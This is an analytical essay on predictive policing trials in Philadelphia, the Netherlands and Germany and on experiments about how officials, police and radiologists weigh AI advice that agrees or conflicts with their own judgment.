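Ratcliffe and colleagues do not give a formula for the randomization, but a hypothetical district can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose it has ten candidate squares, with 12, 10, 8, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2 crimes expected over 1,000 shifts, or 60 in total. A program that always picks the top three squares covers 30 of those crimes.

Another program could give each square a chance of selection proportional to its risk. Because three squares must come up on every shift, the ten chances have to add up to 3. A square with r expected crimes therefore has a chance of

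p = 3 × r / 60 = r / 20

The riskiest square then appears on 60% of shifts and each of the two safest on 10%. To find the expected coverage, multiply each square's risk by its chance and add up the results:

Σ p × r = (12² + 10² + 8² + 3 × 6² + 2 × 4² + 2 × 2²) / 20 = 22.8

Coverage falls by 24%. A gentler program, closer to what the Philadelphia researchers describe, would draw only from the six riskiest squares. Those six have 48 expected crimes in total, so a square with r expected crimes has an r/16 chance of being drawn. Expected coverage is then 26, a loss of 13%.

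| How the program picks three squares | Crimes covered per 1,000 shifts | Shifts on which the riskiest square appears | Chance that it appears three shifts in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top three | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted draw from the top six | 26 | 75% | 42% |
| Weighted draw from all ten | 22.8 | 60% | 22% |
| Equal chance for all ten | 18 | 30% | 3% |

The gentler draw covers one fewer crime every 250 shifts. That loss is too small for officers to notice, but they would see fairly soon that the map had begun to change. Whether varying the map is worthwhile depends on how they respond. If the benefit of a patrol is proportional to both the time officers spend in a square and the square's risk, they would need to spend about 15% more time in the varied squares (30/26) to make up for the lower coverage, or about 32% more with the draw from all ten.

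Random selection can make a forecast less obvious to officers, but it adds no information about crime. The software usually rates a randomly chosen square as less risky than the one it replaced. The benefit of random selection therefore has to come from officers being more willing to follow the map.

### Twenty districts, four conditions

Ratcliffe and colleagues ran the trial with the Philadelphia police. Unlike PredPol's founders, they had no financial stake in the software they were testing, although their team included a deputy police commissioner. They left out the airport district and the district with the least crime, then sorted the other 20 into groups of four with similar incomes, racial makeup and crime. Within each group, they randomly assigned one district to each of four conditions:

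- **Control:** officers had no access to the software and patrolled as usual.
- **Awareness:** officers heard about the day's three squares at roll call and could visit them when they had time.
- **Marked car:** officers got the same information, and one marked police car had the sole job of patrolling the squares.
- **Unmarked car:** an unmarked car did that job, often with officers in plain clothes.

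The property crime phase ran from June to August 2015, between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. After a break for Pope Francis's visit, the researchers reassigned the districts at random. The violent crime phase ran from November 2015 through January 2016, between 6 p.m. and 2 a.m.

Many Philadelphia streets are one-way, so officers had to drive through nearby streets to get back to a square. The researchers therefore counted crimes in each square and the ring of squares around it. The table compares each condition with the control districts. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

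| Condition | Number of property crimes | Odds of any violent crime in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 1.11 (0.43 to 2.75) | 1.62 (0.52 to 5.48) |
| Unmarked car | 1.13 (0.43 to 2.84) | 0.95 (0.28 to 3.12) |
| Marked car | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) | 1.40 (0.43 to 4.52) |

The marked-car districts had an estimated 31% fewer property crimes, but the interval runs from 73% fewer to 78% more. The chance of a property crime was also about 40% lower in the eight hours after the marked car's shift, but that difference was not statistically significant either. The violent crime results are even less certain because the five control districts had only 24 violent crimes in the forecast areas during the whole phase.

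The awareness condition is the closest to ordinary decision support. The estimate does not indicate that this condition reduced property crime, but the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. It is also unclear how often officers in this condition followed the recommendation, because Philadelphia's police cars had no location trackers and the researchers rode only in cars ordered to patrol the squares. Even those cars were often outside their areas. During the property phase, at least half of the observed cars were patrolling their areas for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift.

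In the car districts, the trial tested an order more than advice. It also had no group of marked cars patrolling squares that officers had picked themselves, so it cannot separate the value of the forecast from the value of the car. Jeremy Heffner, HunchLab's product manager, told The Marshall Project that more accurate locations make a good tactic more effective, but that police still need the tactic.

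The forecasts were much better than chance. On days when a control district had a property crime, the three squares had on average 8 to 25 times as much crime for their size as the whole district, depending on the district. They still contained only 18% to 33% as much crime as the best three squares chosen in hindsight. On about 40% of days, a control district had no property crime during the shift, so every square on the map would look wrong.

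### Why a 60% drop was not significant

Taylor and Ratcliffe, in *Was the pope to blame?* (2020), look at the three squares without the ring around them. The squares had a property crime on 3.3% of days in the control districts, compared with 1.3% in the marked-car districts. With five districts in each condition and 90 days, that is about 15 days and 6 days. The marked-car rate is 60% lower, but one or two unusual districts could account for the nine-day difference.

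Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The trial's power to detect a 60% drop was about 14%, so if marked cars did cause a drop that large, about six in seven such trials would miss it. Taylor and Ratcliffe then calculated what would have happened under different designs.

| Change to the trial | Power |
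|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Run the property phase for 180 days instead of 90 | 14% |
| Use marked cars in 15 districts instead of 5 | 24% |
| Use 23 districts per condition, as in a city the size of London | 32% |
| Make the patrol areas 5 times as large | 36% |
| Make the patrol areas 10 times as large | 63% |
| Make the patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% |

Doubling the length of the phase would have made almost no difference to the trial's statistical power, so the pope's visit does not explain why power was low. Extra days in the same ten districts do not even out the differences in crime between them. Combining 23 districts per condition with areas five times as large would give 87% power.

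Larger areas also have drawbacks. At fifteen times the original size, they would cover about 0.4 square miles per district, and Taylor and Ratcliffe assume in their calculation that police would still cut crime there by 60%, which is a large effect to expect from one car. More residents would be subject to extra police attention. The advice would also be less specific, and an officer is less likely to learn something from being sent to a neighborhood than to a particular block.

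CrimeSolutions rates the Philadelphia program "No Effects", based on this one study. That rating is harsh, because the trial had a 14% chance of detecting a 60% drop. Ratcliffe and colleagues call their evidence for marked cars modest, which is fair, and the trial does not establish whether any of the three approaches works.

### Notes from the patrol cars

Eight researchers made 101 ride-alongs in the marked and unmarked cars, 79 of them during the property phase. They asked officers about the squares or let the subject come up in conversation. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) analyzes the researchers' notes.

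One evening during the violent crime phase, two officers complained to an observer about all three of their squares. Two were next to each other near main roads and shops, and the officers thought these made sense. But they said roughly the same squares had come up three nights in a row without a violent crime, and they wondered why anyone would keep sending them there. The third, an unfamiliar square in a quiet corner of the district, made no sense to them because they expected nothing to happen there.

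The researchers did not check the officers' recollection against the maps, but it is plausible. In the gentler draw from the worked example, the riskiest square still appears three shifts in a row 42% of the time, so slight randomization would not have prevented this complaint.

The quiet nights were also weak evidence against the forecast. In the control districts, the forecast areas and the ring around them had about one violent crime every 19 shifts. At that rate, three nights would pass without a crime about 85% of the time, compared with about 94% for randomly placed areas of the same size. By Bayes' rule, three quiet nights should lower the odds that the forecast is better than chance by only about 10%, and by less if the patrol may have prevented crimes. An officer would need months of such nights to learn much about the software, and few people would wait that long before forming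 an opinion.

Changes in the map annoyed officers too. One complained that a homicide happened in a square after it had disappeared from the map. Another square had appeared only after a robbery. It is unclear from the notes why the first square disappeared. It may have fallen in the rankings, or the random draw may not have selected it. The maps showed only the three chosen squares, so an officer could not have told the difference. Random selection will sometimes remove a high-risk square just before a crime, and this will look like incompetence to an officer who does not know about the draw.

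Many officers rejected the idea of predicting crime. One said that no algorithm could "interpret real life", and another pointed to a man petting a watering can as proof that people are too strange to predict. Some wanted the researchers to ask street officers where the squares should go. A supervisor invited the research team to see "where crime really happens" on the district's own crime maps, although those maps and HunchLab used the same crime data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers accepted the district's maps because they could interpret the past for themselves, whereas the forecast came as an instruction about where to go.

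Officers also had complaints that choosing different squares would not have fixed. The department assigned existing cars to the squares instead of adding new ones, and officers in those cars listened to calls they thought they could not answer. One pair grew angrier with each call they missed. The rules let them back up colleagues who asked for help, but early in the trial many officers did not understand this. An officer in that position may dismiss a square as pointless because the assignment seems to keep them from answering calls, even if the forecast is sound.

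Some officers found the squares useful. One, who had worked in her district for quite a few years, liked that the squares occasionally took her down streets she had never patrolled, and was surprised at how many there were. Others said that repeated visits gave them time to talk with residents and gather information about crime. A more varied map could reduce this benefit, since residents are more likely to talk to an officer they have seen before.

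The officer on the unfamiliar streets gained knowledge of her district, which a crime count would not measure. She did not mention finding any crime there, and as far as the researchers know, no officer in the trial came across the predicted type of crime in progress. Later on the night of the complaints about all three squares, the same two officers drove through the quiet one, found about six children playing in a dark street after curfew, and told them to go inside. The observer noted that some people could see this as harassment, but that the children might have been hit by a car.

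The notes cannot show how common any of these views were. The researchers assigned the ride-along shifts at random but visited some districts more than others, and officers may have spoken differently with an observer in the back seat. The department had already taken part in several large experiments, and the researchers describe it as tolerant of this one but not enthusiastic.

### The comparison the trial left out

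The trial cannot show whether randomization reduced boredom, increased the time officers spent in the squares or affected crime, because all 15 districts that used the software in each phase received slightly randomized squares and the control districts received none. Some officers still complained that the squares were repetitive, but they might have complained more without the randomization.

A direct test would be easier to run than the original trial, because it could measure patrol time instead of crime. Each district could use the top three squares on some days and a weighted draw on others, in random order, while location trackers recorded how long officers stayed in each square. Every shift would produce a useful measurement, even if no crime occurred. Officers could also mark the three squares they expected before seeing the map, which would show whether they avoided the surprising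 squares, the familiar ones or both.

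## Dutch police analysts who replaced the forecasts

Officers in Philadelphia got map squares with no explanation of why the software had picked them. The Dutch police tried to avoid this by having analysts interpret the forecasts and turn them into advice for the managers who planned patrols. The managers came to follow that advice, but by then the analysts had largely stopped basing it on the forecasts.

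*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes how this happened at a police station in a large Dutch city. Waardenburg, who studies how technology changes work, spent 565 hours observing the station's intelligence department between October 2016 and April 2019, and at times did some of its work herself. She also interviewed data scientists, analysts, managers and patrol officers, and uses pseudonyms for all of them. A journal article based on the same fieldwork, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), takes its title from the influence the analysts gained over a system that nobody around them could explain.

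### How the Crime Anticipation System works

The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) forecasts common crimes such as burglary, car theft and robbery. Police data scientists took the idea from PredPol but built their own version so that the police could keep sensitive data in-house and decide which variables to use. They left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) reports that nearly all of the 168 Dutch police stations were using CAS by 2018.

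CAS divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 meters, slightly smaller than PredPol's boxes. For each square, the developers compiled three years of history at two-week intervals, which gives 76 rows of data. Each row has 47 predictive variables and a record of whether the crime in question happened during those two weeks. Twenty-eight of the variables describe past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 describe the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households.

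A logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, turns these variables into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability that the crime will happen in the square, the x's are the variables, and the b's are weights that the software estimates from the historical data. Every week, the system recalculated the probabilities and colored the squares above a threshold, using darker colors for higher risk. Users could also select a four-hour block of the day.

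In an invented example, a quiet square starts with a total of −5.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%. A burglary nearby last week adds 1.1, a long record of burglaries adds 0.9 and the type of housing adds 0.5. These raise the total to −2.5, or a probability of about 7.6%, with the recent burglary contributing most to the increase.

The analysts wanted this kind of breakdown but never got it. One of them, Wendy, said that even the top three variables behind each forecast would help. Another, Fred, said that the right response depended on why a square was red. Fred could suggest a patrol if the reason was past crimes, but if it was that the residents had money, it would be better to warn them to improve their locks.

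The data scientists sent a list of the variables but did not show which ones mattered for a given forecast. They said the mathematics was probably too complex for human reasoning, which is an odd claim about a logistic regression. If CAS worked as Waardenburg describes, each total was a sum of 47 terms plus a constant, and a short program could have sorted the terms for any square. The sorted list would have answered much of Wendy's question, although it would not have shown what causes burglary, and when two variables overlap, the split between them can be arbitrary. Waardenburg treats the algorithm's opacity as a barrier the analysts could not overcome, but in this case it seems to have been at least partly because nobody built a tool to explain the forecasts.

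### A list that managers ignored

The police called these analysts intelligence officers. Before CAS, they had looked up records for colleagues, a low-status job that one of them described as a "shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses". Evaluators from the Dutch police academy suggested giving the intelligence officers the new task because these officers already knew the police databases. The data scientists did not think the officers needed to understand the model to do it.

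Managers did not want to use the map themselves. One told an analyst, "You lost me at http." The analysts therefore prepared a weekly overview. To do this, they had to choose from a drop-down menu 168 times, once for each of six time blocks on seven days for four types of crime. On a typical day, each type of crime had one risky time block and one or two risky areas, so the weekly list contained about 28 timeframes and 56 locations.

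At first the analysts gave the managers every forecast, because they were afraid of leaving out one that might turn out to be right. They also wrongly assumed that the managers would know what each one was based on. The managers found the list far too long. Rudy, one of the managers, said that when predictions were too broad, "we are quick to ignore them".

A manager with a few cars to spare cannot do much with 56 forecast locations, even if all of them are sound. Rudy did not say that the forecasts were obvious or wrong.

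### Five timeframes and two locations

The analysts asked the managers what they wanted, and the managers answered "as little as possible". The analysts cut the list to five timeframes and two locations. They also deleted any forecast that made no sense to them, including burglary forecasts for places where there had been no burglary the week before.

The analysts could have shortened the list without making it more familiar, by keeping the squares with the highest probabilities whether or not they expected to see them. The rule about last week's burglaries has some logic, since one burglary raises the risk of another nearby, but it discards much of what three years of data can add to a week of crime reports. Suppose one square has had eight burglaries in three years but none last week, and another had its only burglary last Tuesday. The first may well be riskier, yet the rule deletes it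 and keeps the second. In the Los Angeles test of PredPol, analysts who concentrated on places with very recent crimes predicted less than half as much crime as the model. The Dutch analysts may have done better, because they knew more than last week's crime map showed.

The analysts lost less by making these cuts than it might seem, because surprising forecasts have no effect if managers ignore the list. A manager who acts on two fairly obvious locations may at least send a car where it would not otherwise have gone.

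The analysts also sometimes preferred unfamiliar hot spots. In November 2017, an analyst, Louisa, had four burglary hot spots to choose from, two that came up regularly and two that otherwise never did. She and a colleague, Ben, picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places and would take varied hot spots more seriously. HunchLab's developers had the same worry in Philadelphia. Louisa and Ben's choice, like the deletions, depended on what their colleagues would accept, and it did not take into account which squares had the higher risk.

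### Suspects on the slide

Managers also wanted local detail, and Rudy wanted the analysts to dare to name suspects. The analysts searched police reports and added notes, for example that the houses had outdated locks or that ex-convicts were living in a rehabilitation center nearby. Sometimes they added the name and photograph of a person who had previously committed crimes in the area.

These details made the forecasts easier to act on but did not explain them, because the analysts did not know why CAS had colored the square. The most troubling addition is the suspects. The developers had kept individuals out of the data to prevent profiling, but the analysts put them back in at the last step, on a slide that seemed to come from the system.

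At a briefing in June 2018, patrol officers saw a slide on which Louisa had linked a suspect to a forecast of nuisance (minor disorder). Several officers said the suspect was a much tougher criminal and it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. Their commander answered that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link, and the officers dropped the matter. They set aside what they knew about the man and accepted a colleague's guess. This looks like automation bias, except that Louisa, not the software, had picked the suspect.

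Managers became much happier with the forecasts in this form and gave the analysts about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Around the same time, the station won a national award for the largest fall in burglaries, 47% in a year, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm.

Waardenburg cautions that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime. Wootton, Davey and colleagues also note in *Better technological security solutions through human-centred design and development* (2023) that the Netherlands had been keeping burglary down through better design and security of residential areas. Because the award went to the largest fall among many stations, the winner probably had an unusually bad year before or some luck in the year it won. Even if patrols did prevent burglaries, the figure cannot show how much CAS contributed,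 because the managers were acting on a handful of forecasts that the analysts had chosen and rewritten.

### Advice without the algorithm

The analysts eventually asked their local IT desk for a tool of their own. It ran on Excel and let them label police reports, retrieve them and look for patterns. It made no predictions, but they could see how it calculated every figure. The head of their department encouraged them to rely on their own expertise, saying that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems".

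Wendy said the analysts would now see a problem themselves, then check it against CAS and find that the system supported their judgment. If they mentioned CAS when it agreed with them and ignored it otherwise, it could make them more confident but could not change their advice. Its agreement was also weak evidence, since CAS and the analysts both relied on police crime reports.

By this stage, the analysts presented their advice on one slide without giving its source. Managers checked their phones during the presentations and then usually did what the analysts recommended. They did not know that the analysts had replaced the forecasts, and the head of the department did not want them told, saying that managers just needed a clear recommendation. Some patrol officers trusted the advice because they thought it came from the algorithm's forecasts, which was no longer true. One was impressed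 by the number of variables in CAS and said that the machine "must really be a monster". Another thought that a neighborhood officer's view was subjective and that the data might lead to a different conclusion.

The analysts benefited from the change. Wendy said they used to wait for managers to give them tasks and now had "a seat at the table". Advisers whose standing depends on being followed have a reason to give advice that people will follow, much like the newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. The analysts seem to have been sincere, though, because they thought their own advice was better.

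After a series of incidents involving drunk or drugged people, one of the analysts' slides recommended testing drivers for alcohol and drugs at particular locations on weekend nights. CAS could mark a place and a time but could not suggest a response. The analysts also used many more sources than CAS did.

Waardenburg studied how the analysts' role changed and does not report whether their choices were more accurate than the system's. The police could have found out with little effort by saving the full CAS list each week and counting the crimes in the squares that the analysts deleted. The forecast did not lead to patrols in those squares, so the counts would have been a fairly reliable test of how many correct forecasts the analysts had deleted.

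### Errors that stayed in the system

The analysts had good reasons to distrust some of the forecasts. When they noticed that CAS often predicted morning burglaries, they searched the police reports for an explanation. If residents leave home at 8:00 and discover a burglary at 18:00, the report gives the whole period. The analysts concluded that CAS used only the start of that period and so treated the burglary as happening at 8:00.

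If the burglary was equally likely at any time in those ten hours, there is a 40% chance that it happened between 8:00 and 12:00, a 40% chance between 12:00 and 16:00, and a 20% chance later. Counting every such case as a morning burglary would send patrols out too early. The analysts proposed a different calculation, but the data scientists wrongly replied that their own was the "only scientifically proven method". Crime researchers had been using aoristic analysis, which spreads each crime over its possible hours, since the late 1990s. The analysts' tool instead used a weighted average of the time windows.

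CAS also forecast car burglaries in areas where, according to the analysts, cars were not allowed. When one analyst emailed the developers about this, the lead data scientist, Dennis, replied that "it really was a parking area". Waardenburg does not say who was right, though a visit to the area could have settled it. If the analysts were right, anyone who knew the street could see that the forecast was absurd, and the developers' reply gave the analysts another reason to stop trusting the system.

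The data scientists worked in another building and met the analysts about twice a year. Dennis later said that they had dropped the matter because people at police stations knew the details of crime best. Fest and colleagues (2023) found a similar distance in a wider study of data professionals in the Dutch police, who were aware of public values but often played down their own responsibilities. As a result, a correction at this station that could have improved forecasts across the country went into one department's spreadsheet.

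Building the software in-house had not brought its makers and users together. The same was true in the German state of Lower Saxony, where the police developed their own system partly so they would understand how it worked. Wootton and colleagues report that the system was still not changing police operations as the force had planned.

### Staff who decide on fraud reports themselves

Another group of Dutch police staff rejected algorithmic advice more directly. They use a tool called Intelligent Crime Reporting to assess citizens' reports of online fraud, such as fake web shops (ALGOPOL, *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police*, 2021). *Algorithmization at the Dutch National Police* (Soares, 2021), an early outline of the research, identifies the tool.

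*Screen-level bureaucrats in the age of algorithms* (Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2024) draws on 45 hours of observation and 12 interviews. Staff welcomed the software's help with administrative work because it gave them structured data and left them more time for cases that needed judgment. They ignored its advice on the decision itself and relied on their professional judgment.

These staff had the report in front of them and made the assessment themselves, so they could ignore the advice without replacing it with anything. Soares and colleagues conclude that an algorithm must be convincing to its users as well as accurate. But observing people who ignore all of the advice does not show how often the tool was right when they were wrong, or whether they would have accepted advice that matched their own view. Researchers tested the second question separately in an experiment with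 Dutch officers.

### Checking burglary alerts in Germany and Switzerland

Some German and Swiss police departments have a person check forecasts before sending them out. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021) draws on three years of research into forecasting there, including a program called PRECOBS. The program looks for burglaries that seem to be the work of professionals, who often strike again nearby within days. When it finds one, it issues an alert for the surrounding area, and a police employee called the operator decides whether to pass the alert on.

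Operators in some departments accepted about 50% of the alerts, while others accepted up to 80%. Many of the rejections had clear reasons. If only a television was missing, and a former partner had taken it back after a breakup, the operator could see that no professional burglar was involved. The same applied to a vacant apartment where someone had apparently broken in to sleep, or a basement from which thieves had taken bicycles. In such cases, the operator had information about the original crime that the program lacked, which is a better reason to reject an alert than finding it unfamiliar.

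Other decisions were harder to check. Several operators spoke of a gut feeling, and one said that after two or three burglaries in a wealthy old neighborhood, there would be more within days, whatever the program's criteria implied. To make the reasoning more explicit, one department required operators to discuss every alert with a second person, and another gave them a checklist with questions such as whether a witness had seen the burglar.

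We cannot tell from acceptance rates alone whether the operators rejected the right alerts. Suppose they accept 50 of 100 alerts, and burglaries follow in five of the accepted areas and two of the rejected ones. That would suggest they can tell good alerts from bad ones. If burglaries followed in three areas in each group, the operators might seem to be guessing, but patrols could have prevented some burglaries in the accepted areas.

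Operators also rejected alerts they believed were correct. One had 20 active at once, far more than the patrols could cover, and chose among them at random. Others tightened the program's criteria when there were too many alerts. Like the Dutch analysts, they shortened the list, but they relied on the program's own measure of quality to select which alerts to keep. Tightening the criteria could still remove a sound warning, and only experienced operators dared to do it.

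Less experienced operators worried about blame. Several hinted that it was safer to accept a doubtful alert than to justify a rejection after a burglary. Accepting a bad alert wastes some patrol time, which few people will notice, but a burglary in a rejected area leaves a victim and a record of who rejected the alert. The Dutch analysts had less to fear from deleting a forecast, because their managers saw only the remaining ones.

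## Experiments on advice that contradicts an official's judgment

Researchers can test whether officials accept advice more readily when it matches their own view by giving similar people different advice on the same case. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) did this with Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’* and concluded that officers trust and follow AI recommendations that fit their professional judgment. Other researchers have studied civil servants who showed no such pattern and doctors who followed wrong advice most of the time.

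### Where to wait for a getaway car

In an online survey, officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, they chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI, based on a system that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

The researchers had first interviewed police officers to learn which place would seem right to them. In the robbery, for example, the suspects left in a fast car, and officers said that such robbers almost always take the highway. Advice to wait near the highway entrance therefore matched their judgment, while advice to wait at the other place contradicted it. The researchers randomly chose which advice each officer got and whether it came with a one-sentence explanation.

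About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 of them completed 294 scenarios. They rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Advice | Average trust without an explanation | Average trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Fitted professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

In the researchers' statistical model, the overall gap is 0.38 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.62. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and even the contradicting advice scored well above 4, the midpoint of the scale. A somewhat lower score does not prove bias, because a user who doesn't know how good a tool is has reason to trust surprising advice a little less.

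Part of the gap may not be due to the advice. Among officers who got no explanation, those who received advice that fit their judgment also scored 0.57 points higher on general trust in technology. Selten and colleagues suggest that the advice may have caused this difference. If it arose by chance, the 0.53-point gap between these two groups partly reflects their different levels of general trust in technology. The two groups that got explanations had nearly equal trust in technology, and the gap between them was only 0.27 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

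The claim that officers *follow* advice that fits their judgment is harder to check, because the researchers do not report how often officers followed fitting and contradicting advice. They report only that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. In their model, the chance of following a recommendation is about 58% at a trust score of 5 and 63% at a score of 6. At that rate, a gap of 0.38 points in trust would change about two decisions in a hundred.

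The published figures also imply officers followed about 58% of all recommendations. If they had ignored the AI, they would have agreed with it no more than half the time, because 162 of the 294 recommendations were against the place officers were likely to prefer. The AI therefore seems to have swayed some of them, but it is unclear whether toward their usual choice or away from it. A fifth group of officers chose without any recommendation and could have served as a baseline, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not test their hypotheses.

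Without that baseline, we also cannot tell whether officers gave extra weight to advice that matched their judgment or discounted advice that contradicted it. Health Education England, a training body for the country's health service, treats these as separate errors. Its guidance defines confirmation bias as accepting AI output uncritically because it agrees with one's intuition, and rejection bias as dismissing output without due consideration because it disagrees.

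The experiment's design limits what it can show about surprising recommendations in three ways. The researchers decided which advice contradicted the profession's judgment without first asking each officer for a choice, so some "contradicting" advice probably matched what that officer would have done. Neither place was the right answer, so rejecting the advice was neither correct nor mistaken. Each officer saw at most three cases, too few to form a view of the tool.

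### Explaining unexpected advice

Explanations raised trust by an average of 0.13 points, with an interval from -0.13 to 0.40. They raised trust in contradicting advice, which most needs explaining, by 0.25 points and left trust in fitting advice unchanged. If that pattern is real, explanations halved the gap in trust between the two kinds of advice. But it may be noise, since the interval for the change in the gap runs from a narrowing of 0.89 points to a widening of 0.37.

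Selten and colleagues found no effect, but they tell practitioners that AI systems do not overturn professional intuition "even if they are well-explained", which goes further than their data.

The explanations also gave officers little new information. When the AI recommended the less obvious place in the burglary case, officers read that burglars often flee along quiet roads. An experienced officer already has an opinion about that. A fact the officer did not have, such as a road closure, would be a better reason to change plans, but the experiment did not test explanations of that kind.

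In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), retired police officers and members of the public used a crime forecasting system with text, visual or combined explanations. The combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

A good explanation of a surprising recommendation should make people switch more often when the AI is right and less often when it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures both by having people choose an answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Participants with no experience of AI switched 51% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 40% of the time when the AI was wrong. Text explanations made wrong suggestions more convincing to these participants, who switched 73% of the time when a wrong suggestion came with one.

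Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), two of whom worked on the earlier police experiment, take up this problem in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*. They define the goal as reliance that avoids both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance. Trust scores cannot measure that, because higher trust is an improvement only if the advice deserves it.

### Selective adherence among citizens and civil servants

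Three Dutch experiments in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), provide the best-known evidence for selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits a prior view or stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of how teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

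In the first study, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as a lack of automation bias, but participants could still have followed both sources too readily.

The second study, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also tested selective adherence by varying the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This looks like an ordinary human bias that algorithmic advice does not remove. Higher adherence alone does not show that the advice had more influence, because people who hold the stereotype may have been inclined to judge that teacher harshly anyway.

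The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the pattern in the second study may instead be weaker among officials. Selten and colleagues say their finding is consistent with the earlier evidence on stereotypes, but the only one of those earlier studies that tested officials did not find selective adherence.

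### Psychologists and triage advice

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students a mock AI's recommendations on how to assess and triage patients. Participants trusted the AI more and accepted its recommendations more often when these matched their initial diagnosis.

The finding on trust is more informative than the one on acceptance. A psychologist who always ignored the AI would still "accept" every recommendation that matched their own diagnosis and reject every one that didn't, so the acceptance rates would be 100% and 0%. A large gap between the rates would therefore appear even if the advice had no influence, whether or not the psychologist was right to ignore it.

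Participants who claimed more expertise were more skeptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgment. As in the two-option example, this skepticism is reasonable only if their confidence was justified.

### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* that a bad recommendation can do a lot of harm, because professionals don't always favor their own judgment. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI and to place each image in a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, the researchers deliberately made 12 wrong.

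| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With a wrong suggestion, the least experienced radiologists misjudged about ten of the 12 images. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and they still misjudged more than half of the images. Because every image came with a suggestion, the experiment cannot show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made alone. Harder images might explain part of the drop in accuracy from 80% to 20%, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

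The radiologists had some reason to trust the tool, because it had been right ten times in a row. In the two-option example at the start, even eight matches and two clashes would raise a source's expected accuracy to about 84%, so a user who is right 80% of the time would switch at the next clash. The researchers then lowered the tool's accuracy to 70% without warning. A hospital could accidentally cause a similar drop by testing a tool on easy cases and then using it on hard ones.

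Incorrect AI advice can also affect what a doctor looks at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods. Such advice may keep a doctor from looking closely enough to form a judgment, rather than overturn one the doctor has already formed.

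However, radiologists do not always defer to AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites an analysis of radiologists' beliefs about X-rays by Agarwal and colleagues, who concluded that the radiologists gave AI advice too little weight relative to their own views. Profession alone therefore does not determine which bias people show.

### Strong opinions that move but do not switch

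One explanation is that people resist advice when they already hold a strong view. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid tested this with 377 US residents, who each looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

Participants changed their estimates most when they were almost certain and the AI contradicted them. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less rose from an average of 2.5% to 32% after an "over 21" verdict. Those who had put it at 90% or more fell from 98% to 78% after an "under 21" verdict. Participants who leaned only slightly against the AI's verdict moved by about eight percentage points. When the advice confirmed a strong view, the average change was less than one point.

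This is nearly the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies if we take the first estimates literally. The AI gave an "over 21" verdict for about 83% of the people over 21 and 30% of the others, so the verdict should multiply the odds by 83/30, or about 2.8. Someone who starts at 2.5% should then move to about 7%, and someone who starts at 45% should move to 69%. Participants moved to about 32% and 53%, respectively.

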